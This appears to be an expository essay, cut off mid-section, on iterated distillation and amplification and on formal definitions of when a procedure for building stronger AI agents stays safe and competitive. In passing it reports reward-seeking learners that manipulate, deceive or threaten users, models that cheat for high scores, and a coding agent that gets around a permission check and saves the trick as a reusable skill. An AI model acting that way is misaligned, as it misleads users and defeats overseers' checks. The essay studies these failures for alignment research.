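# Safe scalability: formal definitions for procedures that build stronger AI agents from weaker ones

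## What is an iterated agent-improvement procedure?

An iterated agent-improvement procedure is a way of building a capable AI system in rounds. Developers start with a weak agent that they have reason to trust, use it to help produce a somewhat stronger one, and then repeat the process with the stronger agent. The best-known example is iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which Paul Christiano developed in a series of essays and papers. According to LessWrong's reference page *Iterated Amplification*, the aim is for each new AI to be slightly smarter than the one that helped build it and still aligned, meaning that it still tries to do what its users want.

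The idea has since moved some way into practice. The company Deep Cogito, in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), released a family of language models that it says it trained with IDA. In a looser sense the largest developers work this way too: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that their models have contributed to their own development, as the news outlet Transformer reports in *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

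An *agent*, in this literature, is anything that maps what it observes to what it does. Christiano often uses *policy* to mean the same thing. A question-answering program is an agent because it maps questions to answers. Each round of improvement starts from a *base agent* and produces a *successor*.

### Why anyone would work in rounds

To train a machine-learning system, developers need a training signal, which measures how well the system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a short program can determine the result of a game. For labelling photographs or driving, people can supply the signal by doing the task themselves or by judging the machine's performance. But tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network are too large for one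 person to perform or to take in well enough to judge. Developers could wait several years to see whether the economy grew, but that signal would arrive far too slowly for a system to learn from it.

Developers can fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system strongly optimized to raise reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

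*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that standard alignment methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback still depend on people judging a model's outputs accurately. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix faults in other models. They picked faults that public benchmarks already measure, partly so that fixes could be tested against a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. They contrast this work with tasks that are hard to supervise, where a human judge can miss errors.

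Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), the usual introduction to Christiano's scheme, describes a trade-off in how developers train an agent. They can train it broadly, by rewarding it for long-run results. The agent may then find strategies that no human would think of, but its objective will be at best almost right, and fully optimizing an almost-right objective could be disastrous. Or they can train it narrowly, for instance to copy an expert. This is much less risky because the agent stays within the range of known human behavior, but it also keeps the agent from becoming much better than the expert. IDA is meant to keep training narrow and gain the extra ability by giving the expert helpers.

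### The loop

Cotra writes the procedure as a short piece of pseudocode. With an index for the rounds, it comes to this:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is a human, and A[n] is the agent after n rounds. *Amplification* means using many calls to an agent, usually with a human in charge and more time, to reach better decisions than one call would give. Amplify(H, A[n]) is therefore a slow composite system made up of H, as many copies of A[n] as she needs, and notes and other tools. *Distillation* means training a fast agent to reproduce what the slow system does, or to satisfy it. The *overseer* is the person or system whose judgment is used to train the next agent, which here is the whole composite system. H stays the same from round to round while the agents helping her improve.

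Christiano illustrates amplification in *Capability amplification* (2019) by asking whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Asked directly, the base agent answers "I don't know." A person with twenty seconds and access to the agent can work it out. She first asks how to quantify solubility, and the agent replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much salt dissolves in a liter, and it answers 360 grams. She asks the same about sugar, and it answers 2 kilograms. She divides the second amount by the first and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

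The agent could already answer the three small questions, and the person contributed the plan and the division, so the agent itself has not become smarter. Christiano writes A⁺ for the combined system, which can answer a question that A alone could not.

His example ends with the amplification. To finish the round, developers would collect many such questions with the combined system's answers, and train a new agent to give those answers directly. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018, the successor learns only from the question and the final answer, not the subquestions, so it may well reach the answer by a quite different route. In the next round, a person with a harder problem can use a single call to compare salt with sugar. This works only if the training questions include the kind of subquestion that people will want to ask, as well as the questions that interest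 the developers for their own sake.

The agent's mistakes reach the successor in the same way. If the agent had given the figure for salt as 36 grams, the person would have concluded that sugar is more than fifty times as soluble as salt, and the successor would have learned this error.

Cotra assumes that imitation alone can bring A[0] close to human level. Her example is a personal assistant, with one copy scheduling team meetings, another ordering lunch and a third balancing the budget while H combines the results. A reader objected that this starting point is misleading, citing an exchange in which Christiano said he would probably correct it. The loop doesn't need a first agent that is close to human level. In the 2018 version, the agent begins by answering at random, so its help is useless and the person answers only the few questions she can manage alone. The agent learns those answers,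 and she can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that it can handle. The process repeats with progressively harder questions.

Another reader worked out how quickly the number of people the agent imitates grows. Suppose A[0] is a rock, and the amplified system is always one person with two copies of the current agent. Then A[1] imitates one person, A[2] imitates 1 + 2 = 3, A[3] imitates 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, and A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1. After twenty rounds that is slightly more than a million people. Distillation makes this practical. Christiano's working assumption is that the agent runs in one second and the amplified version may take a day. If developers skipped distillation and amplified the day-long system directly, a person who called it 86,400 times in a row (the number of one-second calls that fit in a day) would wait about 237 years for all the replies.

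### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano and Cotra both explain the loop using AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search that explores 1,600 simulated lines of play. The network's move probabilities steer the search toward promising branches, and its estimates score the positions reached. The search usually finds much stronger moves than the network's first guess. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search, and used the improved network to run a better search. In this loop, the search is the amplification step and the training is the distillation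 step. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain from each iteration as small, but starting from random play, three days of iterations were enough to produce a program that beat an earlier champion version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

Search amplified the network greatly. After a longer, 40-day run, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first guess without searching, a little below the version of AlphaGo that defeated the European champion in 2015. With search, its rating was 5,185. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about three games in four.

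DeepMind also tested each new network in 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced the best network only if the new one won more than 55 percent. A successor program, AlphaZero, skipped this test and updated a single network continually. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. So, at least in Go, the loop can produce stronger agents without a check at each step.

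I would not carry that over to other domains, because the weak point of the analogy is its reliance on the rules of Go, which end every game and determine who won. DeepMind trained the network's estimates against those results, so a wrong estimate did not last. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, Alex Mennen (2018) explains that if the network rates a bad position too highly, the search will steer toward it, the games that follow will go badly, and training will lower the rating. Charlie Steiner made a related point in the comments under Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), that somebody wins a simulated game even when both sides play at random, so there is always some signal from outside.

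"What the user wants" has no final score. Christiano and colleagues say they have no external measure of a good answer, and that the standard is only implicit in how the person chooses to combine the pieces. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) distinguishes the method behind AlphaGo Zero, which reinforces an existing training signal, from iterated amplification, which has to build one from scratch. Christiano conceded to Steiner that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

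### HCH

If distillation were perfect and the rounds went on forever, the final agent would answer any question just as H would if she could consult copies of herself, each of whom could consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano calls this tree of people HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time, so any real agent is an approximation. HCH is useful because it turns a question about machines into one about people, namely whether this tree would give good answers and whether it would be safe to act on them. HCH is a fixed point, a way of answering that another round of amplification would leave unchanged, but a commenter under Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) objected that there are probably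 many fixed points, some of them weird. Christiano would presumably reply, based on *Capability amplification*, that the sequence starting from an agent that does nothing converges to one of them, given some simple assumptions.

### Less safe, or no better

A safely scalable procedure is, roughly, one that stays safe and competitive as the underlying AI techniques improve. A procedure can fall short if a successor is less safe than its base agent, or if it is no better.

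Mennen shows that these are different failures even in Go. A program might aim to win and still lose to moderately good players. Another might be very good at steering the game toward positions with some arbitrary feature, rather than toward a win. According to Mennen, tree search makes AlphaGo Zero more capable and better aimed at winning, while retraining loses a little of each because the network only approximates the search. The program improves because the gains are larger than the losses.

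With a human in the loop, either step could make an agent less safe. Christiano says that amplifying an agent by tree search toward a simple goal in the real world would not preserve its alignment, but he hopes that letting a well-meaning agent think for longer would. Others worry more about distillation. One commenter called making it safe the hardest part of the approach, because an arbitrary training step doesn't guarantee what the new agent will try to do. Safety may depend largely on the kind of training. A reader of Cotra's post thought the scheme was safe if the successor imitates the amplified system, but unsafe if it learns to maximize a reward given by that system. Some support for this comes from *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), a set of lectures about AI in general. In them, Christiano argues that current training methods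 produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

The other failure, in which the agent improves without gaining new abilities, is less alarming but would make the procedure pointless. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) gives an example from a neighboring method, in which a language model trains on its own answers after an exact checker has confirmed them, with no human or stronger model involved. Training helped, and the ceiling on performance rose from round to round. Yet when the experiment allowed many attempts at each problem, the original model overtook the trained one in every run. The training had made the base model's existing abilities easier to use. An amplification step that includes a person might do more, because she contributes plans and judgment,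 but that depends on whether hard tasks can be divided into pieces that she and her helpers can manage. Which tasks can be usefully divided this way is still an open question, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

Christiano has a test case that I find hard to answer. A team must write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member works for only one day and starts out knowing no calculus. Perhaps nothing could teach such a person the theory by evening. In that case, no member ever understands it. The understanding has to be spread across many members, who must still somehow write individual sentences that explain the physics correctly.

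## What does it mean for such a procedure to be safely scalable?

The idea goes back to Christiano's essay *Scalable AI control*, published on the website Arbital. Christiano uses "control" to mean what researchers now usually call alignment. A control technique is *scalable* if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. A technique isn't scalable if it will eventually break down or if researchers must keep fixing it with new ideas.

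A procedure is only scalable relative to a particular kind of progress, because AI doesn't advance along a single scale of capability. Christiano mostly considers simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers, better optimization methods and richer classes of model. He would be happy with a technique that made future systems 1 percent harder to deploy, or that took a fixed amount of work to apply to each new problem. A technique falls short if it depends on insights that nobody has had yet, or on an amount of work that is unknown or large compared with all AI research.

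One way to test a technique for systems that learn from explicit feedback, such as rewards, is to imagine that training keeps improving at optimizing what the feedback measures until, in the limit, the system always picks the output with the highest possible reward. A technique that was safe only because the optimizer was weak will fail at some point as the optimizer improves.

Christiano's test assumes that learning from feedback will remain the dominant method and that nobody will get better at designing rewards. He finds the second assumption implausible, and guesses that doing nothing would turn out fine because people will have learned to make AI do what they want by the time they can build very capable AI. But a car company's safety engineer who expects future cars to include every sensible precaution would still imagine cars without them to find out what is needed. Christiano imagines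 unfavorable kinds of progress for the same reason.

### Three conditions

In slides from a January 2017 talk, Christiano (2017), *Scalable AI control*, the idea becomes a comparison between two systems. The *benchmark AI* is whatever developers could build if they ignored alignment, and its *ingredients* are the techniques and resources that go into it. The *aligned analog* is a second system made from the same ingredients. Christiano has three goals for it:

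1. The aligned analog is aligned.
2. It is nearly as efficient as the benchmark.
3. This continues to hold as the ingredients improve.

A code fragment on one slide illustrates the third goal. It imports a reinforcement-learning algorithm from a module named "capabilities" and defines a function called "hopefully_aligned_agent". When someone invents a better learning algorithm, developers should be able to swap it in without changing the rest of the program.

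The efficiency goal is needed because safety alone is easy to achieve. A spreadsheet, for example, is safe in the sense that it will never try to take over anything. If the aligned version costs much more than the benchmark, Christiano argues, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI will gain influence. Laws or treaties would then have to hold it back, and how hard that is depends on the size of the cost gap.

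Joe Carlsmith's standard in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* is more forgiving. He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, become able to draw out their main beneficial abilities safely, get the main benefits and avoid losing control. The safe system doesn't have to be nearly as cheap as an unsafe rival, so a world that coordinated well enough to pay ten times the price could meet Carlsmith's definition and fail Christiano's second condition. Carlsmith's standard describes an outcome for the world, which depends partly on politics, while Christiano's describes a technique that a developer could use without waiting for everyone else to agree.

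### How two familiar methods fail

Two methods that work tolerably with weak AI fail these conditions in opposite ways.

In the first example in the Arbital essay, the user controls a reinforcement learner's reward with a button and presses it when the learner completes a task they asked for. This would be a reasonable way to control a weak system. But if the learner becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer reliably judge its plans, so it will produce plans that look good to the user rather than plans that are good. Since its only goal is reward, it may also manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get more. The method therefore stops meeting the first condition as its ingredients improve.

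The other method is to copy people. Developers record an expert driver's actions and the car's sensor readings, then train a model to predict what the driver would do. People take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights ahead, even when they expect them. A perfect imitation would include that delay, however good the learning algorithm became. Training a system to avoid crashes and arrive quickly would not reward this delay. The copy may therefore be no more dangerous than the human, but it fails the second condition because it falls further and further behind the benchmark.

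IDA is meant to avoid both failures, since the helpers that give the expert more ability also help with the judging.

### The phrase "safely scalable"

Christiano had used the phrase "safely scalable" in the title of a blog post by early 2017. The clearest explanation comes from Owain Evans, an Oxford researcher, in a grant abstract for a study of IDA with people standing in for the AI. Evans calls a use of machine learning safely scalable if it "becomes increasingly aligned with human interests as the ML components improve." The abstract appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AI Grant Recipients* and again in its *Factored Cognition* (2023).

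Evans writes that existing approaches arguably fail this standard, including reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning (in which a system infers a person's goals from their behavior). In both, the agent can become unaligned once its cognitive resources exceed those of its human overseer. Evans calls IDA a promising alternative because its overseer is meant to stay ahead of the agent during training.

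Evans's definition requires alignment to increase, whereas Christiano's only requires it to hold steady. But Evans's is weaker in that it has no efficiency condition, so a procedure would satisfy it even if its agents kept getting less competitive as they became more aligned.

The phrase never became a standard technical term. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) briefly describes Christiano's scheme without using the phrase, and there seems to be no published formal definition under that name. The two formulations that follow are reconstructions of the essay and the slides, in notation that is not Christiano's.

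### A global version

Let x stand for a set of ingredients, say a learning algorithm with a certain amount of data and computing power. X is the class of all the ingredient sets that developers want to be ready for. P is a procedure that turns ingredients into an agent P(x), and B(x) is the benchmark AI made from the same ingredients. S is the set of agents that have some chosen safety property. Then P is safely scalable over X if, for every x in X,

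P(x) is in S, and

cost_P(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost_B(x) + k.

Here cost_B(x) is the cost of building and running the benchmark, and cost_P(x) is the cost of getting equally good performance from the procedure. Christiano's tolerable 1 percent corresponds to ε = 0.01, and k is a fixed amount of extra work. Copying a human driver fails because no amount of money will make the copy react faster than the human, so cost_P(x) is infinite once the benchmark reacts faster than the human.

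Developers have to fix P first, and the condition must then hold for every x. If they could pick a new P for each x, they could meet the condition by inventing a new safety technique after every advance in AI, which Christiano wants to avoid. But he notes on his slides that each possible kind of AI poses a different problem. X might therefore contain better and better versions of reinforcement learning, while a quite different kind of AI would need its own procedure.

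The larger X is, the more demanding the definition. Even the reward button might pass if X contains only the learning algorithms of one particular year, while perhaps nothing passes if X contains every conceivable algorithm. A claim that a procedure is safely scalable therefore means little until someone specifies X.

Christiano has also proposed a stricter version of the cost condition, in which the share of resources devoted to alignment shrinks toward zero as systems become more powerful. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines a quantity, the *alignment burden*, that could be used to check a condition like this. It is the amount of a stated resource that a given method needs to bring a model of a given capability up to a given safety target. The paper sorts cases by an exponent, α. If α is below 1, which is roughly what Christiano's condition requires, scaling helps. If α is around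 1, alignment keeps pace with capability, and if it is above 1, "alignment debt" accumulates.

Such measurements need care for two reasons. First, an exponent applies to a particular combination of risk, method and evaluation, so a good value for today's method is weak evidence about a different risk. Better methods can also lower the burden over time, but this doesn't count under Christiano's definition because it relies on new insight. Second, the framework separates the alignment that an evaluation observes from the model's true alignment, which determines membership in S and which nobody observes directly. Failures that the evaluation misses add nothing to the measured burden, so a procedure could appear to have a low burden because its tests were poor.

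### A per-round version

The global version compares finished agents and doesn't mention rounds at all. A procedure could pass through a dangerous agent in round five and still deliver a safe one at the end. That would be small comfort if the dangerous agent had helped to train its successor, or had access to anything important in the meantime. Writing A[n] for the agent after n rounds, as before, a per-round version is:

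A[0] is in S;

if A[n] is in S, then A[n+1] is in S;

A[n+1] ≽ A[n].

The symbol ≽ means "is at least as good as", a relation that takes some work to define precisely. If the first two lines hold, every agent in the sequence is safe by induction. This does not establish whether any realistic safety property satisfies those lines.

A procedure that returns the base agent unchanged satisfies all three lines, since A[1] is then identical to A[0] and so just as safe and just as good. But repeating it never produces a stronger agent, so the definition needs a progress condition.

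Requiring every successor to be strictly better than its base agent isn't enough either. Suppose that A[0] scores 50 on some test and the next rounds add 25 points, then 12.5, then 6.25, with each gain half of the one before. Every agent improves on the last, but none ever reaches 100, so the procedure will never catch up with a benchmark AI that scores 120. A better condition is that some A[n] eventually performs as well as B(x), with cost_P(x) covering all the rounds up to that point. This combines the two versions of the definition. The per-round conditions keep the agents safe at each step, while the global conditions ensure that the procedure eventually produces a useful agent with an acceptable cost_P(x).

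*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) pairs safety with progress in a similar way, for a system that proposes changes to its own parameters. At each step n, a gate accepts or rejects the proposed change. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change that is in fact unsafe, and TPRₙ (the true positive rate) the probability that it accepts one that is safe. The paper's "dual conditions" are that

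δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition is meant to leave some chance that the system never accepts an unsafe change, and the second to let it go on accepting improvements forever. A gate that rejects everything, which plays the same role as the rock, satisfies the first condition but fails the second. A gate that accepts everything does the reverse. The second condition depends on the number of improvements, not their size, so a system could satisfy it by accepting infinitely many changes, each half as useful as the one before, and still get stuck below 100.

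The per-round version has another weakness, in its first line. The second line is a conditional, so it guarantees nothing about A[1] if A[0] isn't safe. Developers therefore need independent grounds for trusting the first agent, which the procedure can't supply. The third line doesn't remove that need. If "at least as good" means "at least as able", then improving an agent with bad aims makes matters worse. If it means "at least as good for the user", and the base agent manipulates its user in one conversation out of a hundred, then a successor that does the same still satisfies the line, which only requires it to be no worse than the base agent.

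### Which safety property?

Neither version specifies S. Christiano's writings contain three main candidates. An agent is *benign* if it isn't optimizing for anything its user would not want. It is *intent-aligned* if it is trying to do what its user wants, and *corrigible* if it is disposed to keep its user informed, in control and able to correct it.

Benign is the easiest of the three for a first agent to satisfy. A rock is benign, and so is a program that answers questions at random, like the one Christiano and colleagues started with in their 2018 experiments. It's hard to say that either is *trying* to help anyone. Since a benign agent can be useless, only the progress condition requires the procedure to produce useful agents.

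The difference between alignment and corrigibility appears in more capable agents. Christiano imagines giving an AI an indirect definition of his long-term values and letting it pursue them effectively. The AI would probably take power away from him in the short term, to expand faster or keep him safer. He would call that AI aligned but not corrigible. However, his intuition is that a corrigible agent will also be aligned. Corrigibility is useful in a procedure with many rounds because it keeps the user informed and in charge. If something goes wrong in round five, the user can fix it before round six.

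In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, the researcher Wei Dai questioned whether a weak agent can be corrigible. Wei Dai described Christiano's approach as relying on people having a notion of corrigibility that amplification preserves, roughly "being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control." Wei Dai thought that this required something near a human's ability to understand the user and notice ambiguities, which an early agent would lack. Christiano answered that he had no such threshold in mind, and that an agent should help in these ways to the best of its abilities, however limited. He added that even this wasn't exactly right and that he had no simple definition.

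The standard "the best of its abilities" allows a weak A[0] to belong to S, but a more able agent has to do more to meet it. For example, an assistant that can't detect ambiguity may act on an ambiguous order and still be corrigible, while a successor that notices the ambiguity and acts without asking may not be. So S becomes harder to stay in as the agents improve, even though its definition hasn't changed.

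Stuart Armstrong takes this worry further in *ALBA*, a critique named after an early version of Christiano's scheme. He doubts that "aligned" has a meaning independent of an agent's capacity. He gives the example of a reward function that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few strange ones that people have thought of. An agent too limited to bring about any other circumstances would look aligned. A much more powerful agent with the same reward function may create situations in which the reward no longer matches human happiness. If Armstrong is right, a safe agent can't simply pass its safety on to a more capable one.

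Honest mistakes are harder to deal with. When Christiano says that an aligned agent tries to do what its user wants, he means that it aims at *whatever the user wants*, though it may be wrong about what that is. Wei Dai asked about an AI that infers its user's wishes well in general but never realizes that the user would object to simulating minds that suffer. As Christiano uses the term, an aligned agent can make such mistakes, including catastrophic ones. Wei Dai replied that some errors must be so bad that we would no longer describe the AI as trying to do what the user wants, and that nobody had said how bad an error would have to be.

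Wei Dai then suggested formally defining an AI as X percent aligned if, given unlimited computing power, it would achieve X percent of the greatest value physically possible in the universe. Christiano thought this number would depend too much on things unrelated to alignment, such as whether the AI accidentally blew up the world in a physics experiment. He had no formal alternative, and suspected that there may be no sharp boundary between success and failure. That is tolerable in everyday discussion, but it is a serious gap in the per-round version, because the second line requires a yes or no answer about every agent.

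### One number for safety and ability

A more recent paper, *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025), defines *superalignment*, the alignment of AI that far surpasses people, using measurements rather than a yes-or-no question. It divides the goal into task competence, doing what one is instructed to do, and value conformity, doing what one ought to do. A single ideal utility function U covers both. A model's *capability*, U(A), is the average utility its behavior achieves. Its *capacity*, C(A), is the knowledge and skill it has, whether or not it uses them well.

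For ordinary AI, they call a model A aligned with a human H when |U(A) − U(H)| is smaller than some small number. This can't work for superhuman AI, since a model that did far better than any human would count as misaligned. So for a model whose capacity far exceeds that of every human, superalignment means adjusting the model, without changing its capacity, to minimize

| D_U[U(A), U(H)] − D_C[C(A), C(H)] |,

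where D_U measures how far apart the model and the human are in capability, and D_C how far apart they are in capacity. In words, the model should outdo people in its behavior by as much as it outdoes them in what it knows. Current language models often fall short of this in a familiar way, recognizing harmful content easily and producing it anyway.

The definition usefully separates an AI that doesn't know what people value from one that knows but doesn't act on it. As a definition of safe scalability, though, it is incomplete. Kim and colleagues don't specify the two measures. If D_U is an ordinary distance, which ignores direction, a model that behaves far worse than people could score as well as one that behaves far better. They do describe human capability as a lower bound, but the formula would need to include that bound.

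Combining competence and conformity is riskier. Suppose U is the average of the two on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that scores 9 for competence and 5 for conformity then gets the same U, 7, as a model that scores 7 on both, and most people would much rather live with the second. Kim and colleagues are aware of this danger. When they describe how a superintelligence might turn on people, they separate the two again and consider a system with enormous competence and the wrong values. The reconstructions above keep safety and performance separate, so no gain in performance can make up for leaving S.

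Their formula also holds capacity fixed, so it applies to one model at a time. It does not represent improving ingredients or the cost of an unaligned rival.

### A property of the whole team

In *A general model of safety-oriented AI development*, Wei Dai instead treats safety as a property of the team that develops the AI. The team starts as one or more humans, perhaps with some AI assistants. In each round it builds a new AI and adds it to the team, until AI technology is mature. To keep the process safe, every round must preserve some set of the team's properties, called *invariants*. IDA is one instance of the model, and safe recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself, is another.

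Wei Dai arrived at the model after finding IDA oddly hard to criticize, because whenever someone pointed out a flaw in one technique or invariant, another could take its place. This is unsurprising under the general model, where IDA is one point in a large space of similar procedures. Defenders of IDA may find the alternatives reassuring, but an argument for or against one version may not apply to the next.

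Applying the property to the team instead of the agent changes which procedures count as safe. A somewhat unreliable AI might be acceptable in a team that reliably catches its errors. But a new assistant that is harmless by itself could make the team less safe if the humans came to rely on it too much, or if it learned to manipulate them. One reader of the post liked the model because it prompts people to think about how humans and AIs affect each other at every step. These effects would be easy to miss in the per-round version, where S is a set of agents.

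A failure can also persist through an agent's memory, skills or tools when no human is involved. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The skill earns high scores, so the agent reuses it in later work, and a model trained on records of that work may inherit the habit. The paper's notation for a round of improvement therefore includes the system's memory, skills and tools as well as its model's parameters. An S that covered only the parameters would miss a bad habit stored elsewhere in the system. The notation also includes an *updater*, which generates possible changes, and an *evaluator*, which guides the choice among them, and either may change between rounds.

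Gong and colleagues use "evolutionary safety" for the study of how safety properties are preserved, weakened or restored over repeated updates. The per-round version doesn't allow for restoration. Once some agent falls outside S, the second line guarantees nothing further, even if the developers could roll back to an earlier agent and try again. A definition that allowed for recovery would be easier to satisfy, but it would have to specify how much harm an agent may do before anyone notices.

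A changing evaluator is another problem, because the test for the safety property may change along with the agents. In IDA, the helpers are part of the overseer, so the standard H uses to judge answers in practice may shift from round to round. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers must be able to test standards of behavior independently of the rule they are revising. They must also distinguish drift from changes that people have authorized, since a user may legitimately change their mind about what they want.

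Drift was also one of the main objections to Wei Dai's model. A commenter argued that a team of people and AIs is a "soft" system, that most invariants defined for it would also be soft, and that soft invariants tend to drift over many iterations. The commenter also argued that it would be hard to justify trusting such a team with a particular decision, except by saying that "our team of researchers wouldn't do such a stupid thing." Wei Dai agreed about the drift and thought that finding an invariant both good enough and achievable would be "very hard or maybe just impossible."

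## When is one agent at least as good as another?

The per-round definition relies on the relation ≽, "at least as good as". Christiano's essay on capability amplification gives it a meaning. He wanted to avoid writing down what a powerful AI system should do, because a precise statement of people's goals would be enormously complicated and a simple goal such as "pick the winning move" would leave most of them out. He proposed the easier task of describing a transformation that turns a policy into a better one, which still requires a way to compare two policies.

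### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano starts with a class of policies, 𝒜, that developers can run efficiently, for example everything that a ten-layer neural network could compute. He writes A ≽ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that they think might arise in practice. He doesn't use numbers, but the relation is easier to work with if u(A, s) is a score for how well A does in situation s. Then

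A ≽ B if u(A, s) ≥ u(B, s) for every situation s on the list.

The score reflects how happy people would be, so it covers harm as well as skill, at least in situations that someone thought to list.

The amplified policy A⁺ is usually too slow to belong to 𝒜, so developers have to find a fast policy that can do some of what A⁺ does. Christiano calls a policy C *reachable* from A if A⁺ ≽ C. C is also reachable if a chain of policies in 𝒜 leads from A to C, and each policy in the chain, once amplified, is at least as good as the next. The definition requires the amplified policy to be at least as good as the fast one because the fast policy learns from it, and a one-second agent may not match a day of work.

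Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅, the trivial policy that does nothing. Even then, a chain would only show that suitable agents exist, and developers would still have to train them.

An *obstruction* is a division of 𝒜 into two groups, Low and High, such that no policy in Low, once amplified, is at least as good as any policy in High. A policy is unreachable from ∅ exactly when some obstruction has ∅ in Low and that policy in High. If such an obstruction exists, a chain from ∅ to the policy would need a link that starts in Low and ends in High, and the obstruction rules out every such link. Conversely, if a policy is unreachable, we can put ∅ and everything reachable from it in Low and the rest in High. This division is an obstruction because if some policy in Low could be amplified to match a policy in High, that second policy would also be reachable and would therefore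 be in Low.

Christiano hoped that research would produce an amplification method that reaches many policies and a matching obstruction that proves the method can't reach any others. He also allowed an obstruction to be a number that amplification can't push past some threshold, such as the length of the longest problem a policy can solve.

A failed experiment is weaker evidence than an obstruction, because the experimenters may have missed a route. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) studies which abilities reinforcement learning can bring out of a given language model. Qu measures whether the model can carry out each step of a task separately, and whether it ever produces a complete solution in many attempts. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models that had mastered every step still failed to learn the whole task, because they never produced a complete solution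 during training that could be rewarded. After a modest amount of direct teaching in how to combine the steps, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. The earlier failure was therefore due to the training method. Qu also points out that no finite number of attempts can distinguish a solution the model never produces from one it produces very rarely.

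### Agents that cannot be ranked

Sometimes neither of two policies is at least as good as the other, which can't happen when comparing the sizes of two numbers. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, a November 2026 report by Hindustan Times, gives scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on two tests. Fable scored 69.9 percent to Gemini's 61.2 on a programming test, but 51.4 percent to Gemini's 53.9 on a test of business workflows. If these two tests were the only situations, neither model would be at least as good as the other. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 65.5 and 41.4 percent, below Fable on both, so Fable ≽ Astra on these two tests. Mathematicians call ≽ a *partial* order because it leaves some pairs unranked.

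Christiano defines reachability in two ways that he treats as equivalent. One requires A⁺ to be at least as good as C, and the other requires C to be no better than A⁺. A commenter on the essay noticed that these definitions differ when the order is partial. If C is stronger than A⁺ at one skill and weaker at another, then C is no better than A⁺, but A⁺ isn't at least as good as C.

The looser wording would make reachability almost meaningless. Suppose the amplification step does nothing, so that A⁺ is the same as A, and the starting agent scores 50 out of 100 on each of two skills. An agent with scores of 49 and 100 is no better than the starting agent, since it is weaker at the first skill, so it would count as reachable. An agent with scores of 100 and 99 is no better than the second agent, since it is weaker at the second skill, so a useless procedure would reach near-perfection in two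 steps. The stricter wording correctly limits the reachable agents to those that score 50 or less on both skills.

The order also depends on the list of situations. A longer list makes the comparison more cautious, but a list can be too long. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the list contains every environment a computer program could generate, no policy is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. If policy A seemed to beat policy B in this way, the two would act differently at some point. A program can always generate an environment that leads up to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as B would and no reward to any other. B does better than A in that environment. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", since every policy has some that favor it.

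With a list like that, no amplification step could ever count as an improvement. Christiano's restriction to situations that might arise in practice is therefore essential, but it makes the comparison depend heavily on someone's forecast of those situations. A successor can pass if the list omits the one situation in which it behaves disastrously. More capable agents also create situations that nobody has seen before, which was Armstrong's worry about alignment.

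### Comparing by averages

Hoagy, a contributor to LessWrong, compares agents by their average performance instead. If p(s) is the probability of situation s, then A is at least as good as B when

Σ p(s) · u(A, s) ≥ Σ p(s) · u(B, s).

Each agent now has a single score, so any two agents can be ranked. An average is also much easier to estimate, because developers can test a sample of situations instead of all of them.

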